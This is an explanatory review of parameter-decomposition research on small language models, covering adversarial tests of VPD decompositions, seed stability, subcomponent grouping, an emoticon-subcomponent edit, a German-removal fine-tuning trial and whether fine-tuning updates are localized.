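Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition by running the search for damaging masks on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Text generated with masks from a 20-step search still made some sense.

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model because it gives extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the original model. For comparison, Goodfire reports that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

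VPD still improves on training with random masks alone. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they found masks that made the output worse than random guessing. In an otherwise identical run with adversarial training, the loss improved most for small values of r, where nearly all of the unimportant subcomponents are removed. The adversarial search also helped them identify which subcomponents mattered when they traced how the model made particular predictions. They suspect that many other methods, which remove parts at random or simply remove as much as possible, find subnetworks that do not reflect how the model works.

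### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want a decomposition to withstand every attack. In a network that computes in superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels, but an attacker can make it add up, as in the example of 1,000 subcomponents. If we required robustness to such attacks, we would have to call all 1,000 important on an input where the network makes no real use of them, which would make a short description of the computation impossible.

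They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that people are likely to make in practice. Suppose someone removes the subcomponents that a model uses for biology. That choice doesn't depend on the noise on a legal text, so it is unlikely to combine that noise in a damaging way. If it did so by chance, the damage would probably affect the model's output on only a few texts. A systematic flaw in the decomposition would be more serious, because the same removal could then damage the output on many unrelated texts.

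Requiring one set of r values to work on all 128 texts is meant to expose systematic flaws and keep the search from fitting noise in a single text. The high divergences after 160 and 320 steps are therefore hard to attribute to such noise, although the r values might still depend on peculiarities of that batch. Applying them to new texts would test this. The search may also be too strict, because it can remove one subcomponent of a mechanism and keep the rest, even where the whole mechanism could be removed safely.

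Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim the present decomposition is robust enough. They think much higher robustness is achievable, and they are unsure whether explanations of single inputs can already be combined into an account of the whole model. They consider their current search relatively primitive, and a better one would help.

### Could fine-tuning exploit the same weaknesses?

The practical standard works best when a person chooses which subcomponents to remove, but gradient descent could combine many small changes that each look unimportant, as in the example of 1,000 subcomponents. The attack results show that damaging combinations exist in a real language model. It is only an inference that fine-tuning might find them, and there are several reasons it might not behave like the attack.

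The attack can remove a subcomponent completely, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If the model's next-token scores changed in proportion to the masks, moving the masks 1% of the way from full strength to the values found after 320 steps would produce a divergence of at most 0.4, or 1% of 40.2. It would probably be much lower, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change. The model is not linear, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a small update would do far less damage than the attack.

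The attack can also mask the same subcomponent differently at different positions. Wherever the subcomponent's importance is 1, its mask stays at 1, so the attack can weaken it only at other positions. Fine-tuning changes the weights at every position at once. If it weakened a subcomponent that the model needs for some of the fine-tuning text, the training loss would rise and gradient descent would tend to reverse the change. If the model needed the subcomponent only for other text, this correction would not occur.

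The attack and fine-tuning also have different goals. The attack succeeds if it changes the output in any way, while fine-tuning has to improve predictions on its own data, and most of the attack's combinations would presumably make those predictions worse. But fine-tuning can make changes that the attack cannot, such as strengthening subcomponents and changing their read and write vectors. Even if fine-tuning never finds the attack's combinations, it could find others that improve its predictions.

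The analogy is therefore too weak to predict that fine-tuning will cause the same kind of damage as the attack. But it is a good reason to include subcomponents with zero importance when testing a localization claim.

To check whether this happens, one could fine-tune the 67-million-parameter model on legal text, fit the update with changes in the strength of the subcomponents, and keep only the changes to subcomponents that had zero importance throughout the legal text before fine-tuning. If these changes alone recovered a substantial part of the improvement, fine-tuning would have worked partly through subcomponents that were unnecessary according to the decomposition. As a control, one could randomly flip the signs of these changes. If the improvement then disappeared, it would have depended on many changes working together, as the attack does.

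## Whether the pieces are stable enough to count

If someone claims that fine-tuning changes only 20 pieces of a model, that number should not depend on how they ran the decomposition. VPD's pieces could depend on the random values it starts from, the number of subcomponents allowed and the text used for training. If researchers group the subcomponents into larger components, the count also depends on how they group them.

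### Different random seeds

VPD trains read and write vectors from random starting values set by a seed. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 67-million-parameter model with five different seeds and compared the results by mean maximum cosine similarity. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar subcomponent in another run, then averaged these similarities. Two runs with the same subcomponents, in any order, would score 1. The researchers did the same for transcoders.

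| What the runs have in common | After training | Before training |
|---|---:|---:|
| VPD, rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.012 |
| VPD, write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 | – |
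| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |

Whole pieces are less similar than their vectors because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write vectors and their read vectors. If both are 0.53, the matrices have a similarity of 0.28. The values before training are about chance level. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, but the best match among 3,000 random directions reaches about 0.13.

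The runs therefore agree far more than expected by chance, but much less than one would want for counting pieces. If a piece in one run has a best match of 0.28 in another, that match can account for only 0.28², or 8%, of the squared norm of a change in the piece's strength. The average could mean that all the pieces match loosely, or that about a quarter match almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all. The second case would be much better for a localization test, because one could count the pieces that match.

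Transcoders trained on each layer's activations are far more consistent than VPD, but they lose this advantage when trained on the final output, as VPD is. The training target therefore probably explains much of the difference, since reproducing every activation leaves less freedom than reproducing only the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want VPD to reproduce activations perfectly, because activations include interference from superposition, which doesn't matter for the output.

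### Why the runs disagree

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* lists several possible reasons for differences between runs, some of them harmless. A mechanism with a rank above one can be split in many equivalent ways, like the 50 output pieces in the compressed-computation network, so two runs need not split it the same way. Runs can also differ in attention, because a head compares queries with keys using dot products, which stay the same if the write vectors of the query and key subcomponents rotate together. Adversarial masks should limit this, because the decomposed keys must also work with the original queries, but the paper reports that these write vectors consistently agree less across seeds than other vectors do.

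The decomposition could also be faulty. Its training may have stopped too early, or its pieces may produce the right output by a different computation from the model's.

Grouping the subcomponents raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. If mechanisms of higher rank were the main cause of the disagreement, grouping should have removed most of it. This result is not decisive, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, and two runs might yield the same mechanisms but different groupings.

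Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these similarities matter. They suggest that networks learn well partly because many different settings of the weights work, and that many different decompositions may likewise be equally faithful. They would prefer decompositions from different seeds to match, but consider faithfulness to the model closer to what they want.

### Could a localization claim survive this?

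Two different but faithful decompositions may both be useful for explaining a single prediction, but they can give different counts of changed mechanisms, as the two ways of splitting the identity matrix did.

A localization claim could still hold if the runs differ only within small groups of pieces. Suppose a mechanism has rank three and each run splits it into three pieces differently. An update that strengthens one piece in the first run changes at most three in the second, provided their write vectors are allowed to move towards one another. A claim about 20 pieces might then become a claim about 60, which is still a small share of 9,972. But if the runs mix their pieces across a space of several hundred dimensions, one changed piece in the first run could correspond to several hundred in the second.

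One could test which is closer to the truth by counting how many pieces from one run are needed to reproduce each piece from another. Bushnaq and colleagues report only the single best match.

Researchers have studied the same problem in more detail for sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as sums of a few features from a long learned list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features recurred when they changed the random seed. They concluded that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

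Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they were active.

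Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features in different runs span similar subspaces, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently. This would help a localization claim only if the region were small. In their experiments, its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the activation space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. An update to one feature could be spread over many others in a region that large.

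*PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations. Features from different seeds matched with an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localized the networks' computation is stayed stable across separately trained networks. A localization claim instead needs a count that stays stable across different decompositions of the same network.

The stable features in GPT-2 suggest using only the VPD pieces that recur in most runs as units, and treating everything else as part of the remainder. Nobody seems to have tried this, but Bushnaq and colleagues already have five runs that could be used. If changes to 20 recurring pieces recovered most of the improvement from fine-tuning, the result would depend much less on the seed. If few pieces recurred, or if most of the improvement were in the remainder, the claim that fine-tuning changes only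 a few mechanisms would fail for this decomposition.

### Allowing more subcomponents

Feature splitting could also make the count unreliable. In methods that decompose activations, the number of pieces often grows with the number allowed. If the same happened in parameter decomposition, "few" would mean little, because a researcher could get almost any total by changing that limit.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the count is stable by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual 38,912 subcomponents. In each case, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive at the end, and the reconstruction quality and the number used per position stayed about the same. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed.

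VPD requires unimportant pieces to be harmless when they are present, which discourages splitting just as it rules out a lookup table. Suppose that a mechanism copies any input in a plane, and that a decomposition replaces it with 20 narrow pieces, each copying one of 20 evenly spaced directions. On an input along one of these directions, the matching piece gives the correct output only if the other 19 are switched off. At full strength, the others add nine times the correct output. With random masks, they add 4.5 times the correct output on average, so the total is 5.5 times what it should be.

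This is good evidence against endless splitting, at least in this model. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

But the experiment doesn't address the differences between seeds, because the total number of pieces can stay the same even when the pieces themselves change. For example, both ways of splitting the identity matrix produced two pieces, but the same update changed a different number of them in each split. A localization claim depends on how many pieces an update changes, so a stable total is not enough to support one.

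The same difficulty affects another of their checks. They looked for subcomponents in the smallest run whose write vectors had a similarity above 0.5 with more than one subcomponent in the largest run, a sign that VPD may have split them. Only 2.7% did, compared with 57% of features when they compared small and large per-layer transcoders. But the average best match between the write vectors of VPD runs is only 0.48, so many subcomponents probably had no match above 0.5, let alone two. The 2.7% is therefore weaker evidence about splitting than the flat total is.

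Even the total number of subcomponents depends on how "alive" is defined. The main decomposition has 9,972 alive subcomponents if their average importance must exceed one in a million. The capacity experiment has no more than 7,000, but there a subcomponent is alive if it activates at least once per million tokens. If every nonzero importance counted as an activation, any subcomponent that met the first definition should also meet the second, so the second count presumably ignores very small importances. A report that an update changed 20 out of 7,000 subcomponents should therefore also give the threshold used to count them.

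### When two pieces are one mechanism

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents with the same description-length formula that led to APD's losses. They choose the groups that minimize

Σ sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is its rank. A group is important wherever any of its subcomponents is.

For example, two rank-one pieces might each be important at 1,000 positions, with k = 10,000 and α = 10. Identifying a group takes about 13.3 bits, and each rank takes 10. Describing the pieces separately takes 2,000 × (13.3 + 10), or about 46,600 bits. If they occur together half the time, a merged group is important at 1,500 positions and takes 1,500 × (13.3 + 20), or about 49,900 bits, so they stay separate. If they occur together 90% of the time, the merged group is important at 1,100 positions and takes about 36,600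 bits, so they count as one mechanism.

Rearranging APD's threshold for merging two equally frequent pieces gives the general condition

α < [c / (1 − c)] · (log₂k / 2)

where c is the fraction of one piece's positions at which the other is also important. For k = 10,000 and α = 10, the dividing line is at c = 60%. With α = 1, it falls to 13%.

The grouping procedure is also partly random. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing at random among roughly the five best-scoring merges. This helps it avoid bad early choices, but repeated runs can produce different groups from the same subcomponents. A localization result should hold over several runs and over a range of α chosen before anyone looks at the update.

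Mayner's informal, unreviewed experiment at Goodfire suggests that shared importance is at least a sensible basis for grouping subcomponents. He used 20 published decompositions of toy networks to compare ten measures of which subcomponents belong together. Shared importance recovered the known mechanisms almost perfectly, while the best gradient-based measure scored only 0.25 out of 1, even though he gave every method the correct number of groups.

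Rounding the importances to 0 or 1 lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.98 with a cutoff of 0.1, and to 0.76 with a cutoff of 0.01, which Bushnaq and colleagues use by default. The toy results may not carry over to a language model, but the cutoff is another setting that could change the count.

For the 67-million-parameter model, where nobody knows the correct groups, Mayner measured how much the model's predictions changed when only some of the groups were switched on. Groups based on shared importance did better than all the alternatives that gave a valid result. He had first chosen the number of groups on separate text, averaging over three grouping methods. The best number was 1,024, with an average error of 0.0080, but the error was only 0.0094 with 512 groups and 0.0118 with 4,096. The error varies so little across this range that it is hard to insist on any one number of mechanisms.

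Grouping by shared importance also requires the importances to be informative. In 27 decompositions with planted groups, they were not, and this method did no better than chance. A measure based on Fisher information scored 0.36, though it had failed on the published toy decompositions. Mayner treats this result as a special case, not as a reason to prefer Fisher information in general.

### The data that decide what matters

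Which pieces are important at the same time depends on the text. Two pieces might be important together half the time in general text and 90% of the time in legal text, so with α = 10 they would count as two mechanisms in general text and one in legal text. The choice of data also affects the subcomponents themselves.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* gives a simple example in the toy network with five features, two dimensions and an extra identity matrix. The paper's targeted method puts everything that the chosen inputs don't use into the residual component. When the inputs contained only the second feature, the method found one piece of the identity matrix, the part that passes this feature through. When they contained three features, it found the whole matrix, which has rank two.

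The effect is much larger in the 67-million-parameter model. Using only two Python prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the method found 77 subcomponents. The same prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. If two subcomponents always act together with the same relative strength, a single rank-one subcomponent can often replace them, and many subcomponents act together this way when there are only two short prompts.

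The two prompts put a rough upper limit on the number of pieces needed, which helps explain why the number is small. Each prompt has three tokens and the first is the same in both, so every matrix receives only five different inputs. Five rank-one pieces are enough to reproduce what a matrix does with five inputs, so 120 are enough for all 24 matrices, however many mechanisms the model uses on these prompts.

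These pieces were also much more consistent than those of the full decomposition. Two seeds gave similar results, especially for the read vectors. Of the 77 pieces, 69 closely matched pieces found from one prompt alone: 18 had matches only from the numpy prompt, 19 only from the pandas prompt, and 32 from both. This consistency is encouraging for studying these two prompts, but it is weak evidence that the pieces would be good units for an update that affects other text, because such narrow data leave little room for runs to differ.

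Decomposing on a small fine-tuning dataset could make an update look localized because the method cannot distinguish many mechanisms using so little data. A larger target dataset reduces this problem. For CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, the method found 1,638 subcomponents.

Even that list may be incomplete. To look for backup mechanisms, the paper compared removing a subcomponent from the whole model with removing it from a version that kept only the active subcomponents. If the removal does damage only in the reduced version, something in the rest of the model is probably compensating. This happened in some cases in the CSS decomposition and in a toy network trained to copy a number through either of two attention layers. In the toy network, the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces.

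How rare a mechanism is before fine-tuning also matters. The commenter who worried about circuits for deception guessed that such a circuit might be active on one in 10,000 pretraining tokens, rather than one in 10 million. VPD trained on about 13 billion token positions, counting repeats. A circuit active on one in 10,000 of them would have been active about 1.3 million times, which gives VPD a reasonable chance of finding it. At one in 10 million, the circuit would have been active only about 1,300 times, or once every 305 batches, and would not count as alive.

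The developers' reply about circuits that are active everywhere doesn't address this change in frequency. They do mention another exception, that VPD may not separate circuits that always occur together. If two such mechanisms also wrote in the same direction and responded with a constant ratio of strengths, VPD could represent them as one piece. If fine-tuning then strengthened only one of them, the update would appear as a change in that piece's read vector, and we would not learn that there had been two mechanisms.

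A mixture of general text and text like the fine-tuning data would help with both problems. Suppose a mechanism matters on one in 10 million tokens of general text but one in 1,000 tokens of legal text. If legal text made up 10% of the mixture, the mechanism would matter on about one token in 10,000, which would be more than a million times during the VPD run. The researcher should choose the mixture before looking at the update, and repeat the decomposition with different shares of legal text, such as 5% and 20%. If the number of changed pieces rose from 20 to 200 as the share grew, the low count at 5% would have been due to the choice of data.

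## Changing a model through its pieces: a hand edit and a fine-tuning trial

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Researchers can test this without first agreeing on how many mechanisms a model has. Two experiments on the 67-million-parameter model have done so. In one, researchers rewrote a single subcomponent by hand. In the other, a researcher chose a few subcomponents, and gradient descent adjusted their strength.

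### Rewriting an emoticon subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after eyes such as ":" or ";". Because colons also appear in ordinary prose and code, they needed a part of the model that responds to a colon only when it begins an emoticon. They found six such subcomponents in the third layer, in the matrix that carries the MLP neurons' output back to the rest of the network, and picked one.

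Let U and V be its write and read vectors, and let û be the direction that raises the model's score for "o", scaled to length one. The edit replaces U with −αû, where α sets the strength of the new output:

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

The change in the weights therefore has two parts:

ΔW = −UVᵀ − αûVᵀ

The first part removes the subcomponent, and the second makes its read vector trigger a new output. α has a minus sign in front of it because V·x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. If V·x is −2 and α is 3, the second part adds 6û to the activations, which raises the score for "o".

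Removing the subcomponent would not have been enough. A model that loses a piece usually switches to its next most likely prediction, so an edit has to write something new to get a particular new answer. In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents that help the model close an angle bracket. The probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model's predictions shifted towards other closing marks.

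In the terms of the localization test, the edit changes one subcomponent's strength by −1 and its write vector by −αû, and leaves no remainder. (If û is not at right angles to U, part of the second change also counts as a change in strength.)

A test that allowed only changes in strength would still handle this edit badly. Suppose that U has length one and is at right angles to û, and that α is 3. Removing U then accounts for a tenth of the update's squared norm. The other nine tenths would go into the remainder unless other subcomponents happened to fit them, so the test would leave most of the update unexplained even though the edit changed exactly one piece.

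### Side effects of the edit

Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models at two sets of token positions. The first set covers the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the chosen subcomponent is important. The second covers every position where the subcomponent is unimportant, in text from the whole dataset.

For comparison, the researchers trained LoRAs on the same matrix. Each training example was a token where the subcomponent is important, usually the eyes of an emoticon, with 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the LoRA for predicting "o" after the eyes and penalized changes to the predictions on the other 40 tokens. They trained some LoRAs on 10 examples, or about 400 tokens, and others on 947, or about 39,000. They varied α for the hand edit and the size of the penalty for the LoRAs to compare how much disturbance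 each method caused for a given probability of "o".

The LoRAs trained on 10 examples disturbed the text near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. Those trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. Goodfire describes the edit's off-target effects as "similarly low" to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap.

The better-trained LoRAs had fewer side effects than the hand edit, even though they could change anything in the matrix and the hand edit could change only one subcomponent. An update that changes few pieces can therefore have more effects on the output than an unrestricted one, so a localization test has to measure the number of pieces changed separately from the effects on the output.

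One reason a change to one piece might spread is that VPD trains subcomponents to be harmless to remove where they are unimportant, but not to be harmless to rewrite. The emoticon subcomponent responds weakly to some other tokens. Its old output there may have been too small to matter, but the edit replaces it with a different and possibly stronger one. This must explain at least some of the disturbance before an emoticon, because the model reads from left to right and a change at one position cannot affect earlier predictions.

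The new output also has to pass through the fourth layer, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing a direction that raises the score for "o" but interferes less with that layer. The interference could be worse than usual in this model because its input and output tokens share one embedding matrix. Writing û therefore adds the vector that represents an "o" in the input, and the fourth layer may process it partly as an input "o".

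A LoRA might avoid some of these side effects by using more subcomponents. Suppose two subcomponents each respond to emoticons with a strength of 1, but one responds to colons in computer code with a strength of 0.1 and the other with −0.1. An edit that reads from only one of them will disturb code, but an edit that reads from their sum will respond to emoticons with a strength of 2 and won't respond to the colons in code. Nobody has checked whether the emoticon LoRAs worked this way.

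The number of effects also depends on which piece changes. In the bracket experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues removed all but one of the fourth layer's relevant attention-output subcomponents, and the probability of the correct bracket fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this subcomponent acts like a constant offset that keeps later activations at their usual size. Fine-tuning that changed only this subcomponent would satisfy the localization claim but might alter almost everything the model does.

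Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the emoticon task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They call the investigation very preliminary, and the editing technique was the first they tried. Most fine-tuning tasks probably won't correspond so closely to a few subcomponents.

The researchers also measured success narrowly, averaging the probability of "o" over only the tokens where the edited subcomponent is active. An emoticon that activates only the other five subcomponents would therefore not count against the edit. Goodfire's statement that the edited model predicts *all* emoticons as shocked faces goes further than this measurement supports. The comparison with LoRA has a similar limit, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the LoRAs' training examples, so the LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition.

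### Fine-tuning sixteen numbers, then one

In June 2026, Bushnaq tried fine-tuning the same model through the same decomposition, as an exploratory hackathon project at Goodfire. He gave each chosen subcomponent a scale factor, m, and froze everything else. The factors start at 1, and training can change the weights only by

ΔW = Σ (mᵢ − 1)UᵢVᵢᵀ

A factor of 0 removes a subcomponent, and a negative factor reverses what it writes. The model cannot learn anything new this way. People often speculate that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens skills from pretraining, and Bushnaq says his method takes that idea very literally.

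The task was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English. German seemed to be its best language after English. Training raised the cross-entropy loss on German text from the European Parliament towards 10.83, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. Training also penalized changes to the model's predictions on English text, and Bushnaq wanted the English loss to rise by less than about 0.1. English training text was unlimited, but he varied the amount of German from 2 to 2,048 tokens. He ran each setting with nine random seeds, using different German text for each seed.

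He began with the 16 subcomponents that ranked highest for German, 11 of which are in the last layer. With little German text, adjusting one number for each subcomponent damaged English less than training a rank-one LoRA on all 24 matrices. With more German text, the LoRA caught up and then did better.

A mistake in the design produced the most informative result. Bushnaq had asked for a penalty that preserved English, when he wanted to preserve everything except German, so training did not penalize damage to other languages. Both methods usually damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian, often severely. Both left its ability to handle computer code largely intact, although the training text contained no code.

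A possible reason is that 13 of the 16 subcomponents had automatically generated labels about foreign or non-English text in general. Only one label mentioned German alone, and its subcomponent is in the value matrix of the last attention layer. Bushnaq dropped the other 15 subcomponents and trained only this one's scale factor.

Training made the factor negative in some runs and very large in others. The negative solutions worked better. They reached the target German loss with only four German tokens while keeping the damage to English below 0.1, and they did little damage to French and Spanish. The table compares them with the other methods. The LoRAs' counts of trainable numbers follow from the sizes of the matrices.

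| What training could change | Trainable numbers | German tokens needed | Damage to other languages, with 2,048 German tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One scale factor, negative solution | 1 | 4 | Italian only |
| 16 scale factors | 16 | – | Usually French, Spanish and Italian |
| Rank-one LoRA on the same value matrix | 1,536 | Between 4 and 32 | French, Spanish and Italian; a little to English |
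| Rank-one LoRA on all 24 matrices | 55,296 | 32 | Usually French, Spanish and Italian; sometimes English |
| Rank-four LoRA on all 24 matrices | 221,184 | 32 | Less than with rank one, but still present |

The LoRA on the value matrix is a useful control. It changed the same matrix at the same rank as the single subcomponent, but learned its own read and write vectors, and it still greatly damaged the other languages. The single scale factor's advantage therefore came from more than working in the right matrix. It came from the particular subcomponent or from having only one number to adjust. Training the scale factors of other, randomly chosen subcomponents in that matrix would help separate these two explanations.

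The control also helps explain why the German result differs from the emoticon one, where LoRA came out ahead. In both experiments, LoRA did well on text similar to what its penalty covered. The emoticon LoRAs trained with 10 examples did better than the hand edit near emoticons and worse elsewhere, while those trained with 947 examples had enough varied text to do better in both places. For the German LoRAs, the penalty covered plenty of English but no French. Restricting an update to well-chosen pieces seems most useful when the training data do not cover everything that should stay the same.

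### What the German result leaves open

The comparison of four tokens with 32 leaves out most of the data behind the single scale factor. Bushnaq calls the comparison cheating, in a sense, because VPD had already processed a lot of German during the decomposition, and he used examples of text that activates the subcomponents to interpret them. The LoRAs had neither advantage. The result shows how little *additional* German is needed once the decomposition is done.

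He also chose the single subcomponent after seeing the damage to French, Spanish and Italian. The label gave him a good reason for the choice, but these languages were no longer an independent test of that choice. A prediction about the effect on languages he had not yet examined, such as Dutch or Portuguese, would have been more convincing.

The remaining damage to Italian shows why such predictions matter. Bushnaq had the AI model Claude investigate, and it found that the subcomponent was not purely German. His own brief look at the text that activates the subcomponent seemed to support this. Without the test on Italian, someone who trusted the label would have reported that the update changed only the German mechanism.

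It is also doubtful that this subcomponent contains the model's German ability. A model that had lost only that ability would still assign higher probability to common tokens such as commas and spaces, so it should do better than assigning every token the same probability. With a loss of 10.83, the edited model predicts worse than it would if it had lost only its German.

The negative scale factor fits this explanation. Setting the factor to 0 would show how much the model's German normally depends on the subcomponent. Training instead made the factor negative, so the subcomponent wrote the opposite of its usual output. This shows that the subcomponent can disrupt German, but a subcomponent can easily disrupt an ability it does not store. The experiments on facts in GPT-2-small raised a similar doubt, since the best layer for changing a fact was not one the model needed to recall it.

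A negative factor also tests the decomposition harder than VPD's training does, because training checks only factors between 0 and 1 when a subcomponent is unimportant. Suppose the German subcomponent adds 0.01 to some output on French text. Removing it changes that output by 0.01, but a factor of −4 changes it by 0.05. French and Spanish survived the edit, which is some evidence that this subcomponent has little to do with them, beyond what the training losses already required.

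Destroying an ability is probably easier than improving one, because a single badly placed change can ruin a prediction that depends on many mechanisms, while improving the prediction may require all of them to work together. Scale factors might be enough to make the model write more German or fewer emoticons, but Bushnaq has not shown that they can, for example, improve its loss on legal text. For teaching new behavior, he suggests a less restrictive method that would also let subcomponents change along the read and write vectors of other subcomponents. The researcher would choose which subcomponents to connect, and gradient descent would determine the details.

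Bushnaq did not compare the method with edits based on sparse autoencoders, which might have produced a similar result, so it is unclear how much of the result is specific to parameter decomposition. He is unsure what the closest equivalent would be, because an autoencoder's features are directions in a model's activations rather than pieces of its weights. One could add a fixed "less German" vector to the activations, but it would be present even when the text contained no German. AI agents carried out the experiments, which cover only one small model, and the fine-tuning code is not public.

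### Imposed and observed localization

In both experiments, the researchers decided which pieces could change. The emoticon edit would have changed one subcomponent even if it had failed, and the German update would have changed one scale factor whatever the task. The localization was imposed, because the researchers chose the number of changed pieces before training, as they would choose the rank of a LoRA.

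The localization claim is about observed localization, so testing it requires fine-tuning a model in the ordinary way, without favoring any pieces, and then measuring which pieces the update changed. Imposed localization can show that a small change is enough for a task, but not that ordinary fine-tuning makes a small change.

Many restricted updates can achieve the same goal, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments with random 1% subsets of the weights. Those experiments compared task performance. The German trial also compared side effects, which depended heavily on what was trained, even among updates that reached the same German loss.

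The side effects are also indirect evidence of what the LoRAs changed. Reversing the German subcomponent leaves French and Spanish almost untouched, but the LoRAs usually damaged both, so in those runs they must have changed something else. They may have changed the general foreign-language subcomponents, which would be a small change to perhaps a dozen pieces, or they may have changed thousands of pieces slightly. Their outputs alone don't show which.

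Fitting the LoRA updates with the subcomponents could test whether fine-tuning changes only a few mechanisms. One would fit each rank-one LoRA update from the nine seeds with all the alive subcomponents, then rank the subcomponents by how much of the damage to German remains when only their part of the update is kept. If the same dozen foreign-language subcomponents ranked highest for every seed and accounted for most of the damage, that would be observed localization, although in a model where the researcher already knew what to look for. If each seed relied on a different set of several hundred subcomponents, ordinary fine-tuning would have used a broader set than the one Bushnaq imposed. Full fine-tuning would be an even better test because it doesn't limit the rank of the update.

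To check the fitting procedure, researchers could add the single-scale update to an ordinary LoRA update of the same size and see whether the procedure finds it. This planted update would have the advantage of coming from training.

Bushnaq briefly tried a method between the two kinds of localization. He penalized changes to the subcomponents' scale factors so that training would select a few, rather than choosing them himself. This seemed to work, but he did not follow it up. Because the penalty pushes training toward sparse solutions, a small number of changed factors would not show what training does without it. Weakening the penalty step by step could be more informative. If the number of changed factors stayed near ten as the penalty approached zero, training would tend to change only a small set even under little pressure to do so. If the number rose into the thousands, the penalty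 would have caused the earlier sparsity.

Dria's *A Developer Inside a Code Model*, a company blog post, describes one informal attempt to look inside an ordinary update. The update was a rank-32 LoRA that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a code-writing model with 28 layers, on one developer's style using 6,374 files, or about 17 million tokens. Given the start of one line of Rust code, the original model predicted "error" with a probability of 0.039. The tuned model predicted "config", the name the developer uses, with a probability of 0.260. Rank-one pieces in the attention and MLP matrices of eight layers were active for the new prediction.

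Dria concludes that the LoRA redirected the model towards an existing name without teaching it anything new about Rust. This is close to a localization claim, and nobody specified which pieces the LoRA should use. But the example shows which pieces were active after fine-tuning, not which ones had changed. Dria's components browser has the same problem. It lets readers compare the pieces that are alive in layer 13 with and without the LoRA, and presents the difference as the fingerprint of the fine-tuning.

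A LoRA can avoid this confusion because its two small matrices give the update directly. One could decompose the original code model, fit the LoRA's update with the resulting pieces, and check whether the part fitted by a few pieces is enough to turn "error" into "config".

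## Larger pretrained models and what is given up to reach them

Fitting an update like Dria's LoRA requires a decomposition of a model with a billion or more parameters, and researchers disagree about whether VPD can provide one. In May 2026, VPD's developers thought parameter decomposition was more or less ready for the models people care about. In September, Cao and colleagues reported that VPD's pieces for matrices from two larger models were barely more interpretable than chance, if at all. Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), did much better. But ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements that a localization test relies on: the pieces must sum to the weights, and removing any combination of unimportant pieces must preserve the output.

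### One code for features and weights

ASPD ties each piece of a weight matrix to one feature of the model's activations. The most direct way to do this would be to remove each piece, measure how much each feature changes, and penalize pieces that affect many features. With 24,576 pieces and as many features, this would require measuring about 600 million piece-feature pairs at every training step.

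ASPD avoids this by using the same list of numbers for both purposes. An encoder reads the activations at each token and produces a code with one number per feature, of which about 32 are nonzero. A decoder has to rebuild the activations from this code, as in a sparse autoencoder. Each number also switches one rank-one piece of the matrix on or off. If gᵢ is 1 when the code's ith number is above zero and 0 otherwise, ASPD approximates the matrix's output as

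Wx ≈ Σ gᵢ(Vᵢ·x)Uᵢ

Training reduces the error in this approximation and the error in the rebuilt activations. VPD instead learns from changes in the model's final output. Cao and colleagues argue that this signal is poor for a matrix deep inside a large model, because the signal has to pass through every later layer. ASPD compares each matrix's output directly with the correct one, so the number of later layers makes no difference.

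### Results on three models

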